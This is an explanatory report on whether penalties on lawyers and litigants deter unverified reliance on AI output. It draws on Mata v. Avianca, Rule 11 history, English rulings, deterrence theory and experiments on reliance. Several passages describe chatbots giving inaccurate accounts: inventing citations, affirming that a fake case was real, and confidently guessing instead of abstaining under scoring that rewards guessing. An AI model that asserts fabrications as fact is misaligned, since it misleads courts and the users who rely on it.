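# Do Penalties on Individual Users Deter Unverified Reliance on AI Tools?

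## What are users punished for, and under which rules?

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT sometimes present false content as fact, an error usually called a hallucination. Since 2023, courts and regulators in several countries have punished people who passed on hallucinations without checking them. The most visible offenders are lawyers who file briefs citing court decisions that do not exist, though self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer, do the same. By the start of June 2026, researcher Damien Charlotin's database held 1,058 such cases from the United States alone, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

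A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in a case, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's fees, a reprimand, removal from the case or dismissal of the case itself. Judges defend sanctions mainly as a deterrent, meant to make the person punished and everyone who hears of it check AI output next time. People disagree about whether sanctions have this effect, and about whether penalties on users overlook the companies that design and market the tools. Both disputes depend partly on what the existing rules punish.

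### How a false citation arises, and how to check one

In the citation "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", the numbers refer to page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which collects decisions of the federal appeals courts. The brackets give the court and the year. A language model learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text, and this format appears there so often that the model reproduces it without error. But no pattern connects the case name to the page number, so a model that has not retained that particular fact can produce a correctly formatted citation that is wrong.

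*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. The bound is tight only where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do with dates and page numbers. For facts without a pattern, the share that appears only once in the training text sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to output "I don't know", but most tests developers use to judge their models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score.

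Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, gave 21 models legal questions drawn from real American opinions and asked for the cases the court had relied on, with no search tool available. No model scored above 7 out of 100. When they failed, 20 of the 21 named a specific case more than 94% of the time instead of abstaining. The benchmark also marks down real cases that the original court did not cite, so these rates do not count only invented cases. Instructing the models to admit uncertainty reduced the number of confident wrong answers but did not increase the number of right ones.

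Rates of outright fabrication are lower. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% were false in the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% in the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 unchecked citations would contain at least one false one about 22% of the time at the lowest rate and 74% of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. Connecting a model to a legal database helps but does not eliminate the problem. Commercial research tools built that way still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a 2025 study that UNC Law Library cites.

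Verification means comparing the output with the original source. The work involved depends on the kind of error, and Liu and colleagues distinguish five: a case that does not exist, a real citation attached to the wrong case name, a wrong page reference, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the point. Searching a case-law database reveals a nonexistent case or a mismatched name in a minute or two, and at least one such database, CourtListener, is free. For example, the *Varghese* citation leads to a different case from a different court. Finding the other errors requires reading the decision. Software can do some of this checking, but the best system Liu and colleagues tested caught 84.4% of the planted errors and also flagged many correct citations.

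Asking the chatbot is no check at all, as the first famous case showed.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was "a super search engine". He first asked it for an argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. He then asked for cases to support that argument, and ChatGPT generated them.

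Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty years, signed and filed the paper on March 1. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. Neither man withdrew the paper. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, searched for the cases, could not find them, and on April 11 and 12 ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On April 25 he swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts of the supposed decisions attached. One of them, *Varghese*, began as a wrongful-death claim and turned into a dispute over an overbooked flight. Schwartz had already looked for the full text of *Varghese* and not found it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and the reply was yes. The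 lawyers did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel ruled on June 22, 2023 that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty, with the two men and their firm jointly liable, and made them send the ruling to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees and got none. He wrote that the amount was "sufficient but not more than necessary" for specific deterrence, meaning the effect on the person punished, and general deterrence, the effect on everyone else. He thought the lawyers were unlikely to do it again, given their remorse and the publicity, which leaves general deterrence as the main reason for the penalty.

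Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library, the two main commercial legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, promptly loaded the fake opinion's text with working links, then removed it within days.

### Rule 11 and its three versions

Castel acted under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the US federal trial courts. A lawyer, or a litigant without one, must sign every paper filed. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them. The signer certifies this based on a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers arguments based on made-up decisions because those decisions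 are not existing law.

The court may sanction any lawyer, law firm or party that broke the rule or is responsible for the breach. A firm shares liability for violations by its partners and employees unless the circumstances are exceptional. A client who has a lawyer cannot be ordered to pay for the lawyer's baseless legal arguments. Self-represented litigants are responsible for what they sign, though the committee that drafts the rule has advised judges since 1983 to take their lack of legal advice into account.

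The rule has gone through three main versions.

| | 1938 | 1983 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer certifies | "Good ground" for the paper, no aim of delay | Reasonable inquiry into facts and law, no improper purpose | The same, and a duty not to keep pressing a point that has lost its basis |
| Test of fault | Subjective bad faith | Objective reasonableness | Objective reasonableness, with a dispute over cases the court starts itself |
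| Sanction | Court may strike the paper; discipline for wilful breach | Court must impose one | Court may impose one, no heavier than deterrence needs |
| Law firm | Not mentioned | Not liable, the Supreme Court held in 1989 | Normally liable with the lawyer |
| Chance to withdraw | None | None | 21 days after the other side serves its motion |

Judges rarely punished anyone under the 1938 text of Rule 11. The drafters of the 1983 version conceded that the rule had "not been effective in deterring abuses" and replaced "may" with "shall", which made sanctions compulsory. The Supreme Court reversed that change in 1993, after complaints that compulsory sanctions discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments and led to disputes about the sanctions themselves. According to the 1993 notes, the rule's purpose is to deter rather than compensate, so a fine ordinarily goes to the court.

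The 21-day period is known as the safe harbor. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the filer and wait. If the filer withdraws or corrects the filing in that time, the opponent cannot take the motion to the judge. A lawyer whose opponent catches an invented case can therefore escape a Rule 11 penalty by promptly withdrawing the filing. The safe harbor does not apply when the judge raises the matter. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), a review of federal decisions, found that judges usually raise the matter themselves in AI cases.

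Federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge who starts sanctions proceedings must find. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires subjective bad faith because the accused lawyer had no chance to withdraw the filing. Under that standard, a careless lawyer who admits the mistake may avoid sanctions. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a New York judge found no bad faith and declined to sanction a lawyer over fake citations. Elsewhere the test is objective, and carelessness can be enough. A California federal judge fined a lawyer whose false citation came from Lexis's own AI tool, holding that good faith in a reputable product was no excuse. Rodriguez wants the rule amended so that the objective test applies everywhere. The rule's text favours that test, since the only support for a stricter one is a remark in the 1993 notes that judges will ordinarily start such proceedings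 only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

### Other powers

Judges can also punish lawyers without relying on Rule 11. Every federal court has inherent power to punish abuse of its process if it finds bad faith, and Castel cited this power as an alternative ground for his order. A federal statute, section 1927 of Title 28, lets courts charge lawyers personally for the extra costs they cause by multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Castel declined to use it because the harms from the fake cases did not include delay. Rule 11 does not apply in appeals courts, which use their own rules and inherent authority. They now respond to unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how AI systems handle missing legal authority.

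Bar discipline is separate from all of this, and a lawyer can lose their licence to practise through it. The traditional candor rule, in New York for example, forbids lawyers from *knowingly* making a false statement to a court or leaving one uncorrected. That rule fits deliberate lies better than it fits a failure to check citations. To close that gap, the State Bar of California has proposed adding to its candor rule a duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate.

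### The English High Court

Other countries apply different rules to similar conduct. In June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) gave the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which covered two cases that judges had referred to the court because of suspected AI use. In one, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. In the other, a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank, the solicitor Abid Hussain had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one that bore the name of the judge it was submitted to.

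Lawyers who research with AI, Sharp held, must check the results against authoritative sources such as the National Archives' database of judgments, just as they answer for a trainee's work. A lawyer who fails to do so faces a range of consequences:

- public admonition, which is unlikely to be enough on its own
- an order to pay costs, including "wasted costs" that the lawyer's conduct caused
- striking out of the case
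- referral to the professional regulator, the likely course whenever a lawyer cites false cases
- proceedings for contempt of court, with up to two years in prison
- referral to the police, for deliberate attempts to pervert the course of justice, where the maximum is life

Negligence can justify a wasted costs order but not a finding of contempt, which requires that the person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Sharp's court referred Forey, the law centre's solicitor and Hussain to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. It did not punish the bank's opponent, who had done the faulty research, because its inquiry concerned the lawyers.

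### Error, failure to check, and cover-up

Castel repeated the settled principle that incorrect legal statements alone draw no sanction, so a lawyer may lose with a long-shot argument without fear of a fine. An invented case is different because nobody can have read it, so citing one proves that the signer did not check. Citing a real case for something it does not hold is weaker evidence, since the lawyer may have read it and misunderstood. In practice, courts punish a failure to check only once it has produced an error and somebody has noticed, which also matters for deterrence. A lawyer who files twenty unchecked citations that all happen to be right has broken the same duty but will almost certainly face no penalty.

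Failures to check also vary in severity. In Castel's view, poor research by Schwartz would have been merely unreasonable, and a judge who must find bad faith could not have punished him for it. LoDuca made no inquiry at all before signing, and Castel counted that alone as bad faith.

The two lawyers' conduct after Avianca's challenge also weighed heavily. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean in March or April. The English cases show the same pattern. Hussain's case involved more than three times as many invented authorities as Forey's, yet Sharp found no basis for contempt against him because he had believed the citations, admitted the failure and reported himself to his regulator. Forey had drafted a reply to the council's lawyers that dismissed the fakes as "cosmetic errors", and she denied using AI but gave no coherent account of where the cases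 came from. The court reasoned that either she had invented them on purpose or her sworn denial was untrue. Both would be contempt, but the court chose not to prosecute her, partly because she was so junior and others had failed to supervise her.

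## How could the threat of a penalty make people check AI output?

Courts see a failure to check AI output only after it has produced an error, so a user who skips checking saves time but risks a penalty that may never come. Deterrence theory, which economists and criminologists developed to explain how the threat of punishment affects crime, treats this choice as a comparison between the time saved and the possible penalty. The theory identifies the quantities that determine whether a threat works, and recent experiments with language models show how people respond to some of them.

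### The cost of checking and the risk of a penalty

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits and need not have unusual motives. Becker meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences.

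For AI output, the offence is skipping the check and the gain is the time saved. A person who weighs the two will check when

p × L > C

Here C is the cost of checking, L is the loss if punished, and p is the chance, as the person sees it, that skipping the check will end in punishment. That chance is itself a product:

p = (chance of an error) × (chance that somebody notices it) × (chance that a court or regulator then punishes it)

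In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin breaks down the certainty of criminal punishment in the same way, into the probability of arrest, the probability of conviction after arrest, and so on. Since p describes what the user believes, a tool's true error rate matters only insofar as the user knows it.

Suppose a lawyer has a draft with 20 citations from a chatbot. Checking each one takes 4 minutes, and the lawyer values an hour at $300, so checking them all takes 80 minutes and costs $400. The lawyer puts the chance of an error somewhere in the draft at 0.3, the chance that somebody notices it at 0.3, and the chance of a penalty after that at 0.5, which makes the overall chance of a penalty 0.045. If the penalty would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $225, which is less than $400, so the lawyer doesn't check. These figures are illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows how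 each affects the decision.

| Change to the example | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Does the lawyer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $225 | $400 | No |
| Penalty rises to $10,000 | $450 | $400 | Yes |
| Each check takes 2 minutes | $225 | $200 | Yes |
| Lawyer puts the chance of an error at 0.01 and the penalty at $110,000 | $165 | $400 | No |

Under the original beliefs, checking is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds about $8,900. Rodriguez reports that federal judges fined individual lawyers between $250 and $7,500 under Rule 11 for AI errors, although a few courts also awarded the other side's fees. A lawyer who held these beliefs and worried only about the fine would therefore never have had enough reason to check.

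The last row of the table matters most because it shows that beliefs about the tool can matter more than the size of the fine. Raising the penalty from $5,000 to $110,000 multiplies the expected loss by 22, but lowering the believed chance of an error from 0.3 to 0.01 divides it by 30. A lawyer who trusts the tool that much would not check for any penalty below about $267,000. Accurate beliefs do not always favour checking. With the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured and the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss on a 20-citation draft is about $555 for GPT-5.1 and $165 for the best GPT-4o model, so a perfectly informed lawyer facing a $5,000 penalty would check the work of GPT-5.1 but not that of the best GPT-4o model.

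The burden of checking deserves as much attention as the penalty because, in the example, halving the time per citation has the same effect as doubling the fine. That burden also varies between users. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for checking, while one who works for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings gets no extra pay for that time. Self-represented litigants may lose no income by checking, but they need far longer to find and read a decision.

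If the lawyer files 50 such drafts without checking, the saving is $20,000 and the expected penalties are $11,250, so the gamble still looks profitable. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one sanction is about 90%. A lawyer who thinks about a whole career instead of the next filing may be unwilling to accept such a high risk of disgrace, even at a profit.

### Why the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the fine

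In the formula, halving p and doubling L cancel out. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought changing the probability of punishment had more effect than changing its size, and that no prominent theory explained why. Risk aversion would have the opposite effect, because a risk-averse person fears a rare heavy loss more than a frequent light one with the same average.

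Later research mostly supports the judges. In a review of work on perceived risk, Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by speed and then severity. Nagin goes further and argues that the certainty of being caught deters people more than anything that happens afterwards. One study behind this view found no apparent deterrent effect when federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, sought much longer prison terms for gun crimes. Another found that young men in the United States raised their estimate of their chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which adult courts take over, but it found no convincing change in the offences they reported. By contrast, a field experiment on unpaid court fines found that an imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin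 concludes that a consequence has to be unpleasant to deter, but need not be draconian.

Several explanations for why harsher penalties deter so little also apply to AI errors. People may not know what the penalties are, which is part of the explanation given by the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. A $10,000 fine cannot deter a lawyer who has never heard of it. Paternoster and Iovanni's review of the research also discusses the hypothesis that severity matters only once punishment is likely enough to make the threat credible. If so, courts should expect higher fines to have little effect while few errors are detected.

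Nagin's own explanation is informal costs, such as the censure of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing. These can exceed the formal penalty, and they tend to follow from being caught, whatever the sentence. Adding them to the example shows why detection should matter more than punishment. Suppose that public exposure of a fake citation would cost the lawyer $3,000 in lost business whether or not a judge imposes a fine. The expected loss is now

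0.3 × 0.3 × ($3,000 + 0.5 × $5,000) = $495

and the lawyer checks. If judges start punishing every error that anyone notices, the figure rises to $720, and doubling the fine has exactly the same effect. If opponents and clerks instead become twice as likely to notice, it rises to $990, because detection triggers both kinds of cost.

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a September 2025 article based on court records and interviews, describes a Hawaii lawyer whom a court fined $100. After a local news outlet covered the case, an opposing attorney brought it up in court, and the lawyer complained that the attention did not help business. The lawyer also said that judges had sanctioned others in the district without anyone hearing of it, since the records are public but hard to find. Even a heavy penalty does little to deter other people if they never hear about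 it.

Criminology applies imperfectly to unverified AI output. Much of it concerns people who knowingly break the law, while a user who forgets to check, or sees no need to, may never have made the comparison in the formula. Findings on specific deterrence may not carry over either. Nagin and colleagues concluded that imprisonment has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. But a prison term doesn't teach a burglar that errors are likely, whereas a fined lawyer goes back to work having learned firsthand that chatbots invent cases.

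### Experiments on stakes and reliance

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced this bias, along with the errors people make by following a recommendation despite evidence against it. That work is now mostly of historical interest, since the automated aids of the time did not answer questions in fluent prose. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), who cite it, ran a more direct test with a language model in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

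Across five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, and the researchers had picked questions that this model almost always got wrong. In the last three experiments (Studies 2, 3 and 4), half the participants also gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The researchers announced these terms once in Study 2 and repeated them before every question in Study 3. In Study 4, they also displayed the AI's advice automatically instead of on request.

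| Study and condition | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

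As expected, participants with money at risk asked for AI advice less often (on average for 4.53 of six questions in Study 3, compared with 5.27 without stakes) and gave more correct answers when AI was available. But these gains were small compared with the effect of the AI. Even with stakes, people who had access to its advice almost never admitted that they didn't know, and they got far fewer answers right than people without it. Stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by similar amounts with and without AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction that AI would weaken this effect.

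The confidence ratings from Study 2 help explain why the money had so little effect. With stakes, participants rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 without AI and at 73.5 with it. If the rating is read as a probability of being right, a participant with AI would expect to gain almost five cents per answer. In fact, 17% of all answers were right and about 81% were wrong, an average loss of about six cents. Participants may have weighed the stakes sensibly but badly underestimated the chance of error. In the formula, access to AI lowered p while the stakes raised L.

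Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer tends to be wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give accurate advice on some questions and faulty advice on others. In their third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. A control group got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Among people who received faulty advice, 42.3% of the rewarded group rejected it, compared with 20.0% of the control group. The rewarded group also followed accurate advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

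This is the strongest result in favour of incentives, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. In the model, the money raises what the user stands to lose by being wrong, while the feedback corrects the user's belief about how often the tool errs. Users outside a laboratory rarely get such feedback. If they don't check, they miss most errors, so each unchecked answer that causes no trouble looks like evidence that the tool is reliable. Even the rewarded group accepted faulty advice more than half the time. They got 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot's advice was faulty, compared with 64.2% when they answered without a chatbot.

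Every wrong answer in the experiments was penalized with certainty and within minutes, whereas court sanctions on lawyers are large, slow and unlikely. Criminologists would expect the experimental penalties to deter better for their size, which makes it more striking that participants still over-relied on the advice. The penalties were tiny, though, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger or reputational stakes might close more of the gap. The film questions were also an extreme case because the advice was nearly always wrong, and the researchers don't know whether people would defer as much to a tool that was usually right.

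Another difficulty is that these studies measure whether people rely on the AI, which doesn't show whether they checked its answer. Someone may reject an answer on a hunch, or check it badly and accept it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked elsewhere for information. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured reliance, while few measured doubt or checking directly. One study it lists, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), recorded how often people solving mazes accepted a simulated AI's wrong prediction. Such data show how far people defer to a machine, but a penalty for failing to verify is meant to make them check first.

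Evidence on the effort of checking is somewhat clearer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better in a study that covered three kinds of task. If checking depends on how likely people think an error is, it helps to tell them which outputs are likely to be wrong.

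### What ordinary users say and do

Outside the laboratory, the reasons people give for checking match the parts of the formula fairly well. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, while 24% said they rarely or never did. Many of those who checked mentioned mistakes they had seen, but some mentioned the consequences, such as embarrassment, sending a client something wrong, a company policy or being responsible for the result. Those who did not check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the tool, or checking defeated the purpose of using it, as in one answer: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra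 step."

These are self-reports, and people probably overstate a habit that sounds responsible. They also suggest that knowing AI makes mistakes is not enough to make people check, since 70% of all respondents thought it did so at least sometimes. People can believe this and still trust the answer in front of them. About 11% of those who answered the question on checking said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of users, one participant likewise said they verified only answers that seemed wrong or unclear. A lawyer who checks only when something looks odd will miss most fabricated citations.

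Actual or expected scrutiny by other people appears to make workers check AI output. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that workers checked output when outsiders might hold them to account for it. A sales and marketing lead described researching reference points even when the output seemed correct, so that they could defend it. The threat here is that a client will ask a difficult question, with no fine needed. This threat is also fairly certain, which fits the view that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty.

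A penalty does nothing to reduce the effort of checking AI output. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. When an answer contained something checkable, users questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Others may have checked elsewhere, which chat logs don't record. About 32% of these answers referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address, so most users who wanted to verify an answer had to find the source themselves.

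### What sanctioned lawyers say

Lawyers caught with false citations have explained themselves in dozens of court filings. These explanations are the closest thing to direct evidence of why the threat of a penalty failed, but they have limits. Lawyers usually write them after a judge orders them to explain why they should not be punished. In courts that must find bad faith before punishing a lawyer, ignorance and haste are partial defences, while a lawyer who admitted thinking an error was unlikely to be noticed would badly damage their case. Some accounts are hard to believe. One New York lawyer told the court about dizziness, then about malware and remote access to the office computers, and said that the filed document contained different cases from the one he had prepared. The accounts also come only from lawyers whom the threat did not deter, so they leave out those who read about *Mata*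 and began checking every citation.

One common explanation is ignorance. 404 Media describes a California appeals court that fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025, more than two years after *Mata*. He had used four different chatbots and said he hadn't known that generative AI often invents sources. If he was telling the truth, he believed the chance of an error was close to zero, and no fine could have made the product of p and L large enough to make him check. A penalty can influence such a person only by informing him. The California court said it was publishing its opinion as a warning, and if the warning works, it will work as much by correcting a belief about chatbots as by causing fear. Each punished lawyer also makes the next claim of ignorance less credible, which gives judges a reason to treat it more strictly.

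Trusting professional tools is a more respectable form of the same mistake. A Louisiana lawyer told the court that she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted research product, without realising that it could generate fictitious authorities. In Washington, DC, a lawyer who had used Lexis's AI assistant admitted to ignoring its warning and said that the tool had never caused a problem before. One would expect this pattern among users who never look for errors and so get no feedback on them. Courts have treated such trust inconsistently. In the case about Lexis's tool in the previous section, the judge fined the lawyer. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a January 2026 ruling in Charlotin's database, another federal judge in California denied sanctions over a nonexistent case because the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law and had been neither reckless nor in bad faith. A lawyer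 who expects that excuse to work will think punishment less likely and be less inclined to check.

Deadlines also come up often. A lawyer in Indiana blamed a three-day deadline and a busy schedule for his failure to review a brief his paralegal had drafted. Checking is harder to fit in just before filing, when time is most valuable. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit on each puzzle cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it did not make people noticeably more likely to follow faulty AI advice, which they did about three-quarters of the time with or without the limit. Short puzzles are not much like legal research, but the result is a reason to doubt that lawyers with more time would have checked. A penalty can still influence decisions made well before the deadline, such as whether to ask the judge for more time or to cite fewer cases.

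The explanation 404 Media found most often was delegation. A Florida lawyer working for free on an appeal had hired a freelance paralegal and did not look up the authorities in the draft. A New York lawyer had not checked the citations in a clerk's draft and attributed the lapse to her husband's recent death. A Texas lawyer said that his law clerk had used AI without his knowledge. In these cases, the person who faced the penalty was not the one who could most easily have checked. The signer may not have known that there was any AI output to check, and was instead judging how reliable a colleague was.

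A penalty can probably do more about delegation than about the other explanations. A signer who knows that a signature carries the risk can change how the office works without understanding language models. The Texas lawyer banned AI for all his staff and began requiring a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. The Louisiana lawyer introduced manual cross-checks in databases without AI. Both described these changes to judges who were deciding whether to punish them, so their accounts are weak evidence of lasting change. Routines can also lapse. Lawyers in Michigan said they already had strict verification procedures, and that the false text slipped through when their internet connection failed while they were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits before a midnight deadline.

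## Did mandatory sanctions make lawyers more careful between 1983 and 1993?

Rule 11 made sanctions mandatory from August 1983 until December 1993. Researchers surveyed lawyers and judges who worked under the rule, and that decade offers better evidence of how the threat of sanctions affects ordinary practice than the accounts of sanctioned lawyers do. The rule's duty to inquire was much the same as the one judges now apply to unchecked AI output.

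The threat of sanctions grew. Kritzer and Zemans, in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* (1993), cite a count of 3 reported cases in which judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions between 1938 and 1976, and 379 between 1983 and 1989. Reported cases are a poor guide to what courts do, since judges publish only some of their decisions, but publishing habits can't plausibly explain so large a rise. In the deterrence formula, the new rule raised the chance that a court would punish a violation once somebody noticed it. Lawyers could respond by checking more carefully or by filing less.

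### The largest survey of lawyers

In spring 1991 Herbert Kritzer, Lawrence Marshall and Frances Kahn Zemans sent a 12-page questionnaire to 4,496 lawyers who had recently handled civil cases in 11 federal districts, from Los Angeles and Chicago to Montana and northern Mississippi. Almost 75% (3,358) replied. The researchers worked under the auspices of the American Judicature Society, a court-reform organisation. Tobias (1994) criticised the project in *Some Realism About Empiricism* but called it the most comprehensive empirical study of the rule.

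The lawyers reported six kinds of experience with Rule 11 over the previous 12 months. Kritzer and Zemans compared the 11 districts using the 2,421 respondents whose federal work was mainly in one of them.

| Experience in the previous 12 months | All lawyers | Lowest district | Highest district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a case in which the court imposed sanctions | 7.7% | 3.7% (Montana) | 11.5% (Northern Illinois) |
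| Had a case with a formal request but no sanction | 23.3% | 14.3% (Western Wisconsin) | 34.1% (Southern Texas) |
| Had a case with a warning or mention in court only | 23.6% | 16.5% (Montana) | 35.4% (Northern Illinois) |
| Had a case in which lawyers raised the rule outside court only | 34.3% | 19.7% (Montana) | 43.9% (Northern Illinois) |
| Changed course although nobody had mentioned the rule | 29.7% | 21.6% (Western Wisconsin) | 39.5% (Northern Illinois) |
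| Declined a case, or advised a client not to sue or to settle | 18.3% | 10.3% (Eastern California) | 29.2% (Northern Mississippi) |

The 29.7% who changed their conduct are the best evidence of general deterrence, because the question covered only cases in which no opponent or judge had raised Rule 11. However, the question did not separate good effects from bad ones. The questionnaire's examples included doing more research, dropping or rewriting a claim, and filing in state court to avoid the rule, so a lawyer who reread every cited decision and one who abandoned a sound claim would both have answered yes.

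The 18.3% figure for lawyers who declined a case also combines different responses. It includes lawyers who, mainly because of Rule 11, had advised a client against a lawsuit "that you thought had some merit", but also those who had advised a client to settle because a suit would be hard to defend, or who had turned away a client for any reason connected with the rule. Both figures count lawyers, not cases, so a lawyer who changed course once counts the same as one who did so every week.

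The districts differed widely, but mostly because their lawyers had different kinds of practice. Lawyers in big-city districts changed their behavior more often than those in nonurban districts (36.8% versus 23.3%). Across the whole sample, the strongest and most consistent predictor of encountering the rule was how much of a lawyer's work was in federal court. After Kritzer and Zemans controlled for such factors, districts differed significantly only in unsuccessful sanctions requests and declined cases.

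The district figures also allow a rough test of whether a more likely penalty deters more. Lawyers changed course more often in districts where more of them had recently seen a court impose a sanction, with a correlation of about 0.6. The share who declined cases was almost unrelated to the share who had seen a sanction (about 0.1). Northern Mississippi had the highest share of lawyers who declined cases but only an average share who had seen a sanction. Eleven districts are too few to prove much, and the first correlation may partly reflect that lawyers who do more federal work see more sanctions and have more chances to change course.

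### More checking before filing

Hess (1992), in *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court*, asked lawyers separately about checking and about dropping claims. In 1985 Washington's state courts had adopted a rule nearly identical to the federal one, so lawyers in Spokane worked under almost the same text in two court systems that enforced it differently. In 1990 Hess surveyed all 1,095 lawyers in Spokane County, and 506 replied. He compared 41 who did at least three-quarters of their civil litigation in federal court with 247 who did at least that share in state court, which gave him something close to a comparison group.

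The federal judges were much stricter. In 1990 they granted 29% of requests for sanctions, while the state judges granted 8%. Sanctions per case filed that year were about 13 times as common in federal court (9 in 708 cases, compared with 4 in 4,193). That was an unusually harsh year, but from August 1983 to 1990 the federal court still imposed 19 sanctions in 6,841 cases, about three times the state rate for 1990. Hess suggests that federal judges were stricter because each kept a case throughout and knew its history, while state judges heard motions in rotation. Some lawyers pointed out that state judges also had to win elections.

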